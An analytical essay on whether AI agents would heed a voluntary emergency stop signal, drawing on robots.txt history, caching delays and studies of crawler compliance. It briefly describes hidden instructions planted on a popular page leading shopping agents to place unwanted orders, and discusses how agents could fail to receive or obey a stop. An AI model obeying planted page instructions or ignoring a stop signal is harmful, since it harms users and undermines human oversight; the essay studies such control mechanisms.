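# Robots.txt and other voluntary stop signals: would AI agents obey an emergency stop?

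## What robots.txt is, and what an emergency stop would need

Robots.txt is a plain text file at the root of a website in which the owner lists the addresses that automated visitors may and may not fetch. Well-behaved software reads the file before requesting anything else and avoids the disallowed addresses. The server does not enforce these rules, so a program that ignores the file can still get the pages. Robots.txt is therefore a voluntary stop signal (a machine-readable request that software not proceed). It works only if the operator, meaning the company or person who runs the software, chooses to comply.

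Website owners have published robots.txt files since 1994, and since 2023 many have directed them at AI companies. This record is the largest body of evidence on how software responds to a voluntary "do not proceed" signal. It is relevant to the newer problem of how to stop AI agents, which are language models that choose and carry out a series of actions, such as browsing, filling in forms or calling other services. If many agents began to do damage at once, on machines belonging to many operators, someone would want to publish a signal asking them all to halt, but how many would obey is an open question.

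### From a mailing list to RFC 9309

In 1993 and 1994 the first web robots caused trouble for the people who ran servers. Some sent requests so fast that they overwhelmed a machine, some fetched the same files repeatedly, and others triggered scripts with side effects, such as recording a vote. Martijn Koster, then at the British software company Nexor, proposed a remedy in February 1994, as Rijo recounts in *Explaining robots.txt* (2026). In *Important*, a post to an early web mailing list, Koster pointed out that the scheme required no change to servers, clients or protocols, and offered it as a partial solution.

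The Web Robots Pages' *A Standard for Robot Exclusion* (1994) sets out the version that most robot authors agreed to on 30 June of that year. No standards body backs it, and it is, in its own words, "not enforced by anybody", with no guarantee that future robots will use it. Three days later, Koster (1994) reported in *ANNOUNCE* that most robots in operation already followed the method or that their authors had promised to support it. It succeeded early partly because the people who wrote most of the world's robots could discuss the rules on one mailing list and were agreeing to restrain their own programs.

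When Bidder's Edge later sent robots through the auction site eBay against eBay's wishes, eWeek's *no bots allowed* compared robots.txt to a "no entry" sign in an open doorway. Koster told the magazine that the file's creators had intended it to work that way.

For 25 years programmers interpreted the 1994 text in their own ways. In July 2019 Google, working with Koster, submitted a draft to the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), the group that sets many of the internet's technical standards. Google estimated at the time that about half a billion websites relied on the protocol. The draft became RFC 9309 in September 2022, under the names of Koster and three Google employees. It defines an Allow line, which the 1994 format lacked, and adds rules for errors, stored copies and file size.

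Compliance with robots.txt remained voluntary under the new standard. In *RFC 9309*, Koster, Illyes and colleagues describe rules that crawlers "are requested to honor" and state that "These rules are not a form of access authorization." The document does use the word MUST in capitals, for instance to say that a crawler that has successfully downloaded the file must follow the rules it can parse. But that word defines what counts as conforming to the standard, and an operator who doesn't claim to conform can ignore it without breaking anything on the server. Owners who want to control access need a security measure such as a login. *RFC 9309* also warns that listing an address in robots.txt makes it public, so a file meant to keep robots out of a directory also shows every reader where the directory is.

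### Reading a file

Suppose a site publishes these five lines:

```
User-agent: *
Disallow: /archive/
Allow: /archive/press/
User-agent: GPTBot
Disallow: /
```

The file has two groups, each starting with a line that names the client it applies to. The asterisk stands for any client not named in another group. GPTBot is the crawler OpenAI uses to collect material for training its models.

GPTBot finds its name in the fourth line and follows only that group. Every address on the site begins with a slash, so "Disallow: /" covers them all, and GPTBot may fetch nothing except robots.txt itself. The Allow line for press releases belongs to the other group, so it does not apply to GPTBot.

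No group names ClaudeBot, the training crawler of the AI company Anthropic, so the asterisk group applies to it. ClaudeBot may not fetch /archive/2019.html, which matches only the Disallow line. The address /archive/press/june.html matches both rules, and the longer one applies. Since /archive/press/ has 15 characters and /archive/ has nine, ClaudeBot may fetch the page. It may also fetch /contact.html, which matches no rule.

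A crawler with its own group ignores the general one. If the owner changed the last line to "Disallow: /drafts/", intending to add one restriction for GPTBot, the crawler would gain access to the whole archive.

The format can express little beyond names and addresses. A site owner cannot state a reason or an expiry time. The owner also cannot let software read an order form but forbid it to submit the form, unless the two steps use different addresses. Each file covers a single host, so shop.example.com needs a separate file from example.com.

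### Crawlers, fetchers and agents

Koster wrote robots.txt for crawlers, programs that fetch pages in bulk on their operator's schedule, for a search index or training data. Operators generally promise that their crawlers will comply. Google, for example, states that its common crawlers always respect robots.txt when they crawl automatically.

A user-triggered fetcher requests a page because a person has just asked an AI assistant a question that the page may answer. Operators disagree about whether robots.txt applies to these fetchers. OpenAI tells site owners that for its fetcher, ChatGPT-User, "robots.txt rules may not apply", because a user initiated the action. Google gives the same reason for its own fetchers, which "generally ignore robots.txt rules". Anthropic says a site can use robots.txt to block its fetcher, Claude-User, just as it can block ClaudeBot.

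The argument for the exemption is that a person with a browser does not consult robots.txt, and a fetcher arguably stands in for the browser. RFC 9309 lends this some support, since it addresses its rules to crawlers and mentions the browser only as an ordinary client. But Anthropic's practice shows that fetchers can technically comply, so OpenAI and Google have chosen to put the user's wishes ahead of the site owner's.

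AI agents strain the scheme further. *Permission Manifests for Web Agents* (2026), which proposes a new permission file, notes that agents navigate complex interfaces and complete whole tasks, and that nobody designed the existing rules for these abilities. According to Google's *Changelog*, on 20 March 2026 the company introduced Google-Agent, a user-agent string (the name a client gives for itself in each web request) for its agents that browse and perform actions at a user's request. Google lists it with the user-triggered fetchers, which generally ignore robots.txt. Anthropic deals with its own task-performing browser, Claude-Agent, separately from the robots for which it promises compliance. Operators have therefore promised the least about the software most able to do harm on a website.

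Crawling triggered by users' actions is also a growing share of the traffic. *Get In, Decide, Prove* (2026), a study of how ready online shops are for AI agents, cites network data in which such crawling grew more than fifteenfold during 2025.

### What changed in 2023

For most of its history, robots.txt dealt mainly with search engines, which send visitors in return for the pages they copy. On 7 August 2023 OpenAI published the name GPTBot and instructions for blocking it, and on 28 September Google added Google-Extended, a name that lets site owners refuse AI training. Owners could now list these names after "User-agent" in their robots.txt files. Calvano's *AI Bots and Robots.txt* used the HTTP Archive, a monthly survey of millions of websites, to count the sites with rules for GPTBot. The number went from zero to almost 125,000 within August and reached 578,000 by November.

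*Who sets the consent signal?* (Lawenda, 2026) reports the broadest recent figure for how many sites opt out of AI training. It is based on an October 2026 crawl of all the Polish, Czech, Slovak, Hungarian and German domains recorded by Common Crawl, a public archive of the web. Of 3,445,751 reachable sites, 45,837 (1.3%) opted out, nearly all of them through robots.txt. The true share is probably somewhat higher, because sites that block Common Crawl's crawler rarely get onto its lists. Sites in a popularity ranking opted out between 3.6 and 13 times as often as the rest, depending on the country.

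Samples of prominent sites therefore give much larger numbers. *State of Web Access 2026* (2026), from Zyte, a company that sells web-scraping tools, covers 11,100 top landing pages and finds that 12.7% name an AI crawler in a Disallow rule. A further 27.2% use the asterisk to disallow all bots, whether or not the owner had AI in mind. IPTC, the news industry's technical standards body, surveyed roughly 500 news publishers for *AI preferences and opt-out signals* and found that 38.1% disallow GPTBot.

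Two findings in these surveys matter for any stop signal. The first is that owners refuse the crawlers they have heard of. In the IPTC sample, only 13.4% of publishers disallow DeepSeekBot and 6.3% disallow Grok, far fewer than disallow GPTBot, though it seems unlikely that publishers object less to those companies. The second is that many owners never made the decision. Lawenda traced 78% of the Czech opt-outs to one template from the shop platform Shoptet, which adds a refusal of AI training to its customers' files unless they change the setting. Archived copies suggest that Shoptet added the line in one release in August or September 2026. Refusals reached 60% to 95% of a platform's sites when the platform switched them on by default, and at most 2.1% when owners had to switch them on themselves. A few intermediaries can therefore spread a signal across a large part of the web in weeks,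 but this also makes it hard to know whose wishes the signal reflects.

### Why a stop for agents would have to be distributed

A company that hosts an agent on its own servers can switch that agent off, but nobody can switch off all the agents when a problem involves many companies. For example, someone might plant hidden instructions on a popular page, and shopping agents from a dozen companies might read them and begin placing orders their users never wanted. Each company could halt its own agents once it understood what was happening, and the shops could block traffic they recognised. But some of the agents might run on private computers, using models that anyone can download, and no company could reach those.

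One could try to build such a switch by requiring every agent to connect to a central service, but every operator would have to consent beforehand, and whoever ran the service would have an alarming amount of power. The alternative is a distributed stop, a signal that an authorised party publishes and that every agent, or every operator, checks for and acts on. People could adopt it without rebuilding anything, an advantage Koster claimed for robots.txt in 1994, but like robots.txt it would depend on voluntary compliance.

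Nobody designed robots.txt for this purpose. It expresses a standing preference about which pages software may read, and it has no means of halting an action already under way. The incentives differ as well. A crawler's operator gains data by ignoring the file, whereas an operator whose agents are spending customers' money by mistake may be glad of a warning. The crawler record serves here as evidence about voluntary signals in general, and an emergency stop (a stop signal meant to halt harmful activity within minutes or hours, across many operators) would have to do considerably more. It could fail at any of six points:

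1. It must arrive in time. An owner can edit robots.txt in a moment, but crawlers return to the file on their own schedule and may work from a stored copy for up to a day.

2. It must reach the software it addresses. Robots.txt sorts visitors by their user-agent strings, and a client can give a false name or one that no site has listed. In an emergency the agents that matter may be ones nobody had heard of the day before.

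3. The receiver must have grounds to believe it. Robots.txt takes its authority from its location, since only someone with control of the server, or a platform acting for the owner, can put a file there. A stop covering thousands of sites has no such natural home. Agents that halted at anyone's word would also give a saboteur an easy way to shut down a competitor or a public service.

4. The receiver must obey. For a crawler this is usually a decision that an engineer makes once, in code. An agent may instead come across the prohibition as text in the middle of a task, where the language model has to weigh it against what its user asked for.

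5. It must spare harmless activity. Halting every agent would also halt the ones booking medical appointments or reading pages aloud to blind users, and operators who suffered a few needless stops would have good reason to disconnect the signal. Website owners already face a version of this problem: *Permission Manifests for Web Agents* describes how, for want of a finer instrument, they resort to blanket blocking that shuts out accessibility tools.

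6. Something must back it when software ignores it. The 1994 text offered nothing of the kind, and RFC 9309 sends owners elsewhere for protection. For agents the backing might be technical, such as blocking their traffic or withdrawing the credentials they need, or it might be a legal penalty for the operator.

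## How quickly a stop signal reaches the software

A website cannot send robots.txt to crawlers, so an owner who edits the file to ban a crawler has to wait for the crawler to read the new version. First, the crawler's stored copy of the old file has to expire. The crawler then has to request the file again, the server has to return it in readable form, and the operator's system has to pass the new rules to the machines that fetch pages. The owner can see in the server log who has downloaded the new file, but gets no confirmation that anyone has applied it.

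### Stored copies

Crawlers store a copy of robots.txt because fetching it again before every page would double their requests. In RFC 9309, Koster and colleagues advise crawlers not to use a stored copy for more than 24 hours unless they cannot reach the file. The rule says SHOULD NOT, which in IETF documents allows exceptions for good reason.

Google generally keeps its copy of a site's robots.txt file for up to 24 hours. It may shorten or lengthen that period if the server sends a max-age value, the number of seconds a copy counts as fresh. Several of its crawlers may share one copy, so a single visit can update them all. Amazon says its systems take about 24 hours to reflect a change, but also that its crawlers may use a copy from the last 30 days, so a site owner who urgently needs a ban to take effect can't count on 24 hours.

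Site owners can use a button in Google's *robots.txt report* to ask Google to fetch the file again "for emergency situations". This is the closest they can come to sending the signal themselves instead of waiting for a crawler to fetch it. The button reaches only Google, and an owner would need a similar arrangement with every other operator. Google's examples are an owner who has unblocked important addresses and one who has fixed an error, so Google seems to have had in mind owners who want its crawler to return.

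A single edit could publish a stop signal on thousands of sites, but each crawler would still pick it up on its own schedule. Under RFC 9309, a crawler should follow at least five redirects when it requests robots.txt, even to a different host, so the sites could all redirect those requests to one shared file.

### How long the wait lasts

If every client refreshes its copy every T hours and the clients' schedules are spread evenly, each client's wait after the owner publishes a stop is equally likely to be anything from zero to T hours. The mean delay is T/2 hours. After t hours the signal has reached a share t/T of the clients, and after T hours it has reached them all.

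| Refresh interval (T) | Mean delay | Reached after 1 hour | Reached after 6 hours | Reached after 24 hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 30 minutes | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 24 hours | 12 hours | 4% | 25% | 100% |
| 168 hours (a week) | 84 hours | 0.6% | 4% | 14% |

The mean delay also determines how much harm the clients do after the signal goes out. N clients that each take r harmful actions an hour will take N × r × T/2 more in total before the signal reaches them. A thousand shopping agents that each place an unwanted order every ten minutes would place 72,000 more if they checked for a stop signal once a day, and 250 more if they checked every five minutes.

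Crawlers have a practical reason to wait a day between checks of robots.txt, since every host has its own file. A crawler that covers ten million hosts and refreshes each file daily makes about 116 requests a second for those files alone, and refreshing them every five minutes would raise this to about 33,000. An emergency stop published at a single address could avoid this delay. If a million agents checked it every five minutes, they would make about 3,300 requests a second in total, which a large content-delivery network can easily serve.

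Many AI clients do not check robots.txt even once a week. Kim, Bock and colleagues (2025), in *Scrapers selectively respect robots.txt directives*, analysed 40 days of traffic to Duke University websites. For three sites with identical robots.txt files, they divided each bot's record into consecutive windows, starting from its first request for the file, using window lengths of 12, 24, 48, 72 and 168 hours. A bot passed at a given length only if it requested the file in every window. Fewer than 40% of AI assistants and AI search crawlers passed at 168 hours, the lowest rate of any category. Archivers and some other kinds of bot consistently re-read the file within 12 hours if they read it at all.

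This is a strict test, because forty days contain only five full weeks and one week without a request is enough to fail. An AI assistant's fetcher visits a site when a user's question leads there, so a week without a request may mean only that nobody asked such a question, and software that isn't visiting a site doesn't need to check its rules. The result can't be used directly as a value of T in the formula.

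In the same study, Kim and colleagues kept a robots.txt file in place for two weeks that asked bots to wait between requests. Nine of the 34 bots they examined never requested the file during that time. Two stricter files were also in place for two weeks each, and in each case 15 of 47 bots never requested the file. Some of these bots followed the rules at least in part, perhaps by chance or because they had a copy from another source. The signal did not reach the rest within two weeks.

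### When the file cannot be read

A server answers every request with a three-digit status code. Codes from 400 to 499 (4xx) mean that something is wrong with the request, such as 404 for a missing page, and codes from 500 to 599 (5xx) mean that the server has failed. Under the standard by Koster and colleagues, a crawler that requests robots.txt and gets a 4xx code may fetch anything on the site. If it gets a 5xx code, or the network fails, it must assume that the owner has forbidden everything. If the failure lasts a long time (the standard gives 30 days as an example), the crawler may treat the file as absent or keep using a stored copy.

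The 5xx rule is the closest thing in the protocol to a stop that takes effect by default. If the server breaks down, or the owner makes it return an error for robots.txt, a conforming crawler has to stay off the whole site, whatever the file used to contain. Every other prohibition requires someone to write a line with the right addresses and crawler names, and even a rule for all clients doesn't bind a crawler that has its own group. Gary Illyes of Google, who co-wrote the standard, explained the reasoning in remarks that appear in Search Engine Roundtable's *500/503 HTTP Status Code On Robots.txt Can Remove Your Site From Google*. He argued that when Google can't tell what the file contains, crawling as if everything were allowed would do more harm than staying away.

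Developers could build agents on the same principle, so that they needed a recent permission to continue and halted when they could not get one. The stop would then work even if the people issuing it could no longer publish anything. But every outage would also halt the agents, and so would an attacker who knocked the permission server offline.

Even this default affects a crawler only when it requests the file. A crawler that stored a copy an hour ago may not encounter the error for another 23 hours. The standard is also not entirely clear about what happens then, because its caching rule lets a crawler keep using an old copy while the file is unreachable. Google stops crawling the site for the first 12 hours, then uses the last good version of the file for the next 30 days while trying to fetch a new one. Amazon states that when its crawlers can't fetch the file, they behave as if it did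 not exist. The same server error can therefore stop Google's crawler but let Amazon's crawl without restrictions, although a copy stored earlier might restrict Amazon's for a time.

An owner who uses the error deliberately also risks losing the site's place in Google's search results. According to Illyes, Google will remove a site whose robots.txt returns 500 or 503 for an extended period, even if every other page is available. Most 4xx replies instead lift the restrictions, so a badly configured firewall that answers requests for robots.txt with 403 ("forbidden") in effect cancels every restriction in the file. The exception is 429 ("too many requests"), which Google treats as a server error.

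### Which AI services read the file

Between 15 September and 10 November 2026, Chen, Canini and colleagues, most of them at the Saudi university KAUST, tested how AI services fetch web pages and what they do with them afterwards (*Fetch, Read, Reuse*, 2026). They ran two websites, one behind the network company Cloudflare and one that answered requests directly, to check that an intermediary wasn't shaping the results. They gave an AI service the address of a test page and asked it to quote an unguessable code hidden there. Each address carried a tag identifying the service, so the server log showed which service had requested the page and when. If a service quoted the correct code without a new request appearing in the log, it had answered from a stored copy.

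The main tests covered the programming interfaces of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, usually with at least three runs for each condition. Most of these tests excluded Google's interface because it read the test pages too unreliably. The team also tried ten consumer apps by hand.

Of the three fetchers, only Anthropic's Claude-User requested robots.txt. It did so at most a second before its first page request, and it made 99.9% of its page requests within an hour of reading the file. To find out how long it kept its copy, the researchers asked Claude about a new page every ten minutes. In both runs, Claude-User requested the file again after 60 to 70 minutes, so a new rule should reach it within about an hour, far sooner than RFC 9309 recommends.

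The log contained no request for robots.txt from OpenAI's ChatGPT-User, and none that the researchers could trace to xAI, whose fetcher identifies itself as an ordinary browser. Of the ten consumer apps, one clearly requested the file before fetching its first page, and five apparently did not. The other four tests were inconclusive or produced no page request.

Chen and colleagues' logs do not establish their conclusion that OpenAI and xAI do not honour robots.txt, because both test sites allowed every crawler on every path and no fetcher had a ban to break. The experiment shows which fetchers read the file, but not what the others would do if they received a ban another way, such as through a copy collected by one of their operator's crawlers. Without such an arrangement, a fetcher that never requests the file has no refresh interval, so a stop signal placed there will never reach it.

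### Refusals sent in reply to a request

A server can avoid the wait for robots.txt by refusing page requests, because the software gets the refusal when it tries to load a page. Google recommends answering with HTTP status code 500, 503 or 429 when a site owner urgently needs to reduce crawling for a few hours or a day or two. Its crawlers slow down when a significant number of URLs return these codes.

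The server can add a Retry-After header to tell the client how long to wait before trying again, but HTTP, the protocol for requesting web pages, does not require the client to comply. Chen and colleagues sent 503 and 429 responses, each with a ten-second Retry-After, and no service waited the ten seconds and then retried. OpenAI's fetcher retried the 503 too early and did not retry the 429. Anthropic's fetcher did not retry either response. xAI's sent five to seven overlapping requests regardless of the server's response.

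None of the three services followed the Retry-After instruction to pause and then resume, so a website under load cannot use it to space out their requests. The results are more encouraging for a stop signal, because a client that gives up has stopped. Two of the three fetchers gave up after a single refusal: Anthropic's in nearly every test, and OpenAI's after a 403, 404 or 429.

However, a refusal of this kind protects only the server that sends it. An agent turned away by one shop can go on to the next, and each shop has to recognise the problem for itself.

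### Old pages in new answers

A stop signal could also be an ordinary web page that agents check before they act. The delay then depends on how long an AI service keeps using a saved copy of the page. Chen and colleagues asked each service about a page, changed the page, and asked again after various intervals. OpenAI's service began to give updated answers after about 30 minutes, while Anthropic's and xAI's gave outdated ones for a day or more. All three used pages fetched for one customer to answer another, so an agent can receive an old copy of a page even if its own user has never asked about it.

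In about 60% of the follow-up questions, OpenAI's service quoted the old version even though its fetcher had just collected the new one. The researchers guess that the service answers from its stored copy while the fetch updates that copy for the next question, but they could not see inside the system to check.

Website owners can use a standard header, Cache-Control, to say how long others may reuse a page. OpenAI and xAI ignored all 19 settings the team tried. Anthropic did too as late as 15 October, but from 17 October its service obeyed one of them, no-store, and fetched pages with that setting again for every question. An operator can evidently change this behaviour for all its customers within days.

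Services might treat established sites differently from the two newly registered test sites, so the researchers also asked the services about eight public addresses. Each address reports a value that only ever rises, such as the length of a blockchain, and the researchers asked about it every 45 minutes for about three days. For most of the addresses, the median answer was nearly current for Google, about an hour old for OpenAI, eight hours old for xAI and eleven hours old for Anthropic. One address was a beacon run by the US standards agency NIST, which publishes a new number every minute and marks it no-store, meaning that caches should not keep a copy. In most rounds, Anthropic's service answered from a copy of the beacon's output that was more than ten days old.

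An emergency page would look much like that beacon, so an agent that read it through one of these tools could still see "all clear" long after the warning was posted. Operators would need a separate check that bypasses the stored copies. Newer versions of Anthropic's fetch tool let developers request a fresh copy, but Chen and colleagues found no such option for OpenAI or xAI.

### Why the withdrawal is late too

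Any delay in delivering a stop signal also delays the signal to resume. Search Engine Roundtable's *Google* (2025) reports that a technician at a large website wanted to upload one robots.txt in the morning to block Google's crawler and another in the afternoon to let it back in. John Mueller, who advises site owners for Google, called this a bad idea because Google stores the file for about a day.

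Suppose a site bans all crawlers for eight hours, and each crawler refreshes its copy of robots.txt every 24 hours. One third of the crawlers read the file during the ban and stay away until their next refresh, 24 hours later. The other two thirds miss the ban entirely. Averaged over all the crawlers, this comes to eight hours of stopping, which is the length the owner asked for. But only a sixth of that time falls during the ban, and the rest comes after the owner has lifted it.

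The results are worse for false alarms. If someone issues a stop by mistake and withdraws it an hour later, about 4% of the clients halt for a whole day each, and almost all of the lost time comes after the withdrawal.

A refusal sent in reply to a page request takes effect at once, but it can also outlast its cause. Chen and colleagues asked AI services about new pages that returned an error, repaired the pages once the first question had ended, and asked again later. Anthropic's service never requested a repaired page again during the test, which ran for up to about 11 hours, and kept reporting that the page was broken. OpenAI's sent no request for about 25 minutes. It then fetched the repaired page, but in 70% of those trials the answer still quoted the original error. xAI's detected the repair promptly after a 503 or 403 error, but not after a 404.

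Google deliberately raises its crawl rate only gradually once a server answers normally again. Search Engine Journal quotes Mueller as saying that there is no defined time for the recovery, and that it makes sense to slow down quickly and speed up cautiously. This suits a crawler because returning a day late does little harm, but an unnecessary day's halt would matter more for an agent that books medical appointments.

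If software checked for the signal more often, it would both stop and resume sooner. Adding an expiry time to the signal would only help it resume sooner, because software that had read the stop could restart without checking again. Robots.txt has no field for an expiry time.

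## How often declared crawlers and fetchers obey

Once a client has read a ban, it stays away only if its operator has programmed it to. Researchers can measure this most directly for declared clients, which give their name in the user-agent string. They can compare the robots.txt rules for each client with the server's log of what it fetched. In early 2025, some well-known crawlers obeyed a complete ban perfectly, while others had compliance scores below 5%. However, studies define compliance differently, and some widely repeated percentages don't measure how often bots disobey.

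### The Duke experiment

Kim and colleagues recorded 130 self-declared bots on 36 Duke University websites in February and March 2025. On one site they ran an experiment, replacing robots.txt with a stricter version several times. The first file left almost the whole site open, to show how the bots behaved without restrictions. The researchers then tried three rules and used a different formula to score each bot's compliance with each one:

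| Rule | What the file asked | A bot's compliance rate | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crawl delay | Wait 30 seconds between requests | Gaps of at least 30 seconds ÷ all gaps between its requests | 0.618 |
| Restricted area | Fetch pages from one section only | Requests for that section or for robots.txt ÷ all its requests | 0.314 |
| Full ban | Fetch no pages | Requests for robots.txt ÷ all its requests | 0.261 |

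Under the full ban, the only requests that comply are those for robots.txt itself, which a crawler may always request. ClaudeBot, GPTBot and Amazonbot each scored 1.0, meaning they requested nothing else. Perplexity's PerplexityBot scored 0.202, Apple's Applebot 0.043 and ByteDance's Bytespider 0.028.

The low scores show what share of each bot's requests were for robots.txt, not how often the bot obeyed the ban. PerplexityBot scored about a fifth because it requested about four pages for every time it requested robots.txt. Applebot requested about 22 pages each time, and Bytespider about 35. A bot that ignored the ban could raise its score by requesting the file more often, even if it fetched just as many pages.

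A crawler that obeys the ban but learns of it late can also score low under this formula. Suppose a crawler fetches 100 pages on the first day of a two-week ban because it is using yesterday's copy of the file, as RFC 9309 permits. If it then requests only robots.txt, once a day for the remaining 13 days, it scores 13/113, or 0.12. So although a score of 1.0 is strong evidence of obedience, a score of 0.1 or 0.2 could come from either a crawler that ignored the ban or one that learned of it a day late.

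### Whether bots obey strict rules less

Kim and colleagues concluded that bots are less likely to comply with stricter rules. This is plausible, since obeying a delay only slows the operator down, while obeying a full ban means it gets no pages from the site. But the falling averages in the table are weak evidence for it, because the researchers weighted each bot by the number of requests it made. A bot that obeys a ban makes hardly any requests, so disobedient bots count for more of the average as the rules get stricter.

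A made-up example shows how large this effect can be. Ten bots are each set to fetch 100 pages from a site, ten of which are in the permitted section. Each bot reads robots.txt twice. Nine bots obey every rule and the tenth obeys none.

| Rule | Requests from the nine obedient bots | Requests from the disobedient bot | Requests that comply | Weighted average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crawl delay | 918 | 102 | 918 of 1,020 | 0.90 |
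| Restricted area | 108 | 102 | 120 of 210 | 0.57 |
| Full ban | 18 | 102 | 20 of 120 | 0.17 |

The average falls from 0.90 to 0.17 even though 90% of the bots obey throughout and none changes its behaviour. The Duke averages could have fallen for the same reason.

The crawl-delay average also probably overstates obedience. A bot that normally visits once an hour will leave 30 seconds between requests whether or not it has read the file. Some bots never requested the file while the delay was in force, so any that scored well were probably slow anyway. RFC 9309 does not define a crawl delay, so a crawler can ignore one and still conform to the standard. The researchers also tested the stricter files on a different group of bots.

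A better test would compare each bot's compliance under the different rules and count every bot once. Three of the largest AI crawlers obeyed the full ban perfectly, so strictness alone did not prevent them from complying. Compliance differed much more between operators than average compliance did between the delay and the ban.

A site owner can still use the weighted average to estimate what traffic to expect during a ban. At Duke, about three quarters of the requests from the bots in the experiment were for forbidden pages. That figure excludes the requests that obedient bots never made, so it cannot show how much traffic the ban prevented.

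### Whether operators keep their promises

In *Somesite I Used To Crawl*, Liu, Luo and colleagues (2025) compared what AI companies promise with what their crawlers do on websites the researchers controlled. They began with 24 names that site owners can list in robots.txt. Three of these, including Google-Extended, are only labels for expressing a preference, and no crawler uses them. Of the other 21, eight visited the test sites in a way that let the researchers judge their behaviour.

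Companies had promised that 11 of the 21 crawlers would obey robots.txt. Six of those 11 visited, and all six obeyed. Meta-ExternalAgent also visited and obeyed, though Meta had published no clear policy for it. Of the eight crawlers that visited, only ByteDance's Bytespider disobeyed. No Hacks, a website with a reference guide to AI user agents, reports that ByteDance has no official documentation page for Bytespider, so ByteDance doesn't seem to have broken a promise.

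The two studies agree about most of the crawlers that both of them tested:

| Client | Duke score under the full ban | Promise found by Liu and colleagues | Result on their sites |
|---|---|---|---|
| ClaudeBot | 1.0 | Yes | Obeyed |
| GPTBot | 1.0 | Yes | Obeyed |
| Amazonbot | 1.0 | Yes | Obeyed |
| ChatGPT-User | 1.0 | Yes | Obeyed |
| PerplexityBot | 0.202 | Yes | No result |
| Applebot | 0.043 | Yes | Obeyed |
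| Bytespider | 0.028 | None found | Disobeyed |

Applebot is the exception. Impostors using its name may have made some requests at Duke. Applebot may also have been slow to pick up the ban, or may have read the Duke file differently than the researchers intended. The score alone is not enough to tell which of these happened.

PerplexityBot is the most likely case of a crawler breaking a promise to obey robots.txt. However, the second study's results don't include it, and the two teams disagree about whether Perplexity had made that promise.

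Six promises kept out of six is encouraging but not much evidence. If each promise had only an 80% chance of holding, all six would still hold about a quarter of the time. The six promises also came from large or well-known organisations with reputations to protect. Liu and colleagues found that some smaller AI-powered apps and crawlers did not respect robots.txt.

They also surveyed 203 professional artists, most of whom did not trust AI companies to respect robots.txt. The tests suggest that this distrust was mostly misplaced at the time for the largest companies' declared crawlers. But 59% of the artists had never heard of robots.txt, so they would not have known to write a ban for crawlers to obey.

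### TollBit's figures

The most widely quoted figures on how often AI bots disobey robots.txt come from TollBit, which monitors bots on publishers' websites. TollBit also sells publishers tools for controlling bots, including a paywall that charges bots for access, so it benefits when robots.txt looks ineffective. Its counts come from real server traffic, but its customers are unusually interested in keeping bots out. In mid-2025, 52.5% of the US sites on its network disallowed GPTBot, compared with 38.1% of the news publishers in IPTC's survey.

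The first issue of TollBit's *State of the Bots* reports that 3.3% of all AI bot requests in the last quarter of 2024 bypassed a robots.txt ban (9.7 million of 294.1 million). TollBit acknowledged that some of the bypasses may have happened because bots had not yet picked up a new ban, which most AI developers say takes 24 to 72 hours.

| Period | Figure | What it counts |
|---|---|---|
| October to December 2024 | 3.3% | Share of AI bots' requests that bypassed robots.txt |
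| April to June 2025 | 13.26% | The same |
| October to December 2025 | 30% | The same |
| January to June 2026 | About 15% | Share of identified AI page-fetchers that reached disallowed addresses on European sites |

TollBit reported more than 26 million requests that bypassed robots.txt in March 2025, well over twice the total for the fourth quarter of 2024.

Press accounts disagree on the share of all AI bot requests that bypassed robots.txt in the fourth quarter of 2025. The trade publication Digiday and TechRadar's *AI bot web traffic is closing in on human usage, experts warn* both give 30%, while other accounts give 13%. TollBit's own report gives 13.26% for the second quarter of 2025, so the accounts that give 13% for the fourth quarter have probably repeated an old number.

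In early 2026, about 15% of identified AI page-fetchers on European sites reached disallowed addresses, according to Search Engine Journal's *OpenAI Says Robots.txt May Not Apply To ChatGPT’s Fetch Bot*. This does not mean that disobedience has halved, because the figure, as worded, is a share of fetchers, whereas the earlier figures are shares of requests. It also leaves out training crawlers and sites outside Europe.

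Even the first three figures are not disobedience rates, because the total includes requests to pages that no one had restricted. Let d be the share of the pages AI bots want that owners have forbidden to them, and let p be the share of those forbidden pages that the bots fetch anyway. TollBit's measure is then

dp / (1 − d + dp).

If the bots ignore one ban in ten (p = 0.1) and site owners forbid a quarter of the pages the bots want, 3.2% of the bots' fetches break a ban. If owners forbid 60% and the bots behave as before, that share rises to 13%. TollBit's figures could therefore have quadrupled between late 2024 and mid-2025 without any bot becoming less obedient.

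New bans probably do not explain the whole increase. TollBit notes that most of its publishers had already banned the best-known bots before 2025, and going from 25% to 60% would take a great many more bans. The mix of bots also changed. Requests from bots that fetch pages to answer users' questions grew by 49% in the first quarter of 2025, and these bots came to outnumber training crawlers in TollBit's traffic. If fetchers obey less often than crawlers, their growing share would raise the overall figure even if no bot changed its behavior.

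*The Agentic Web Index*, published by the company Known Agents, covers more than 5,000 websites and gives a more favourable figure than TollBit, stating that bots follow robots.txt rules 98.5% of the time. TollBit's figure for late 2024 is close to this, since 3.3% of requests bypassed the file and 96.7% did not. The index covers bots of every kind, and only 28% of their traffic is related to AI. Search engine crawlers and search marketing tools make up more than 40%, and AI assistants only 3.8%. Known Agents sells a service that writes robots.txt files automatically, so its commercial interest is the opposite of TollBit's. A site owner who has banned a particular bot would learn more from that bot's own record than from either company's average.

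### Whether fetching a page for a person is crawling

Part of the difference between operators comes from a dispute over whether robots.txt applies to user-triggered fetchers. OpenAI and Google say theirs are exempt because a person initiated the request, and Perplexity says its fetcher, Perplexity-User, generally ignores the file for the same reason. Anthropic claims no exemption and says all three of its bots respect the file. TollBit counts any request for a disallowed address as a bypass, regardless of what the operator has promised.

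The main argument for exempting fetchers from robots.txt is that they act like browsers. This is most convincing when a user pastes in an address and asks for a summary, since site owners have never had a say in which program a reader uses. One visit for one reader also causes none of the trouble that led Koster to propose robots.txt. And some owners who disallow all bots with an asterisk would presumably welcome a visitor who arrives through an assistant.

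The argument is weaker when the user only asks a question, because the assistant then decides whether to search the web and which pages to open. TollBit gives the example of an agent that reads five media sites to answer one prompt. The user may never learn which sites the assistant visited. OpenAI's and Google's wording covers this case as well as the one where the user pastes an address.

Fetchers can also produce as much traffic as crawlers. In the last quarter of 2024, ChatGPT-User made about 65 requests per page on TollBit's network, compared with about four for GPTBot, and it accounted for 15.6% of all AI bot traffic, more than any other bot. By TollBit's count, AI applications sent sites only one visitor for about every 135 page fetches in the second quarter of 2025. People who read a summary in a chat window don't see the page's advertisements or take out a subscription, as visitors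 might.

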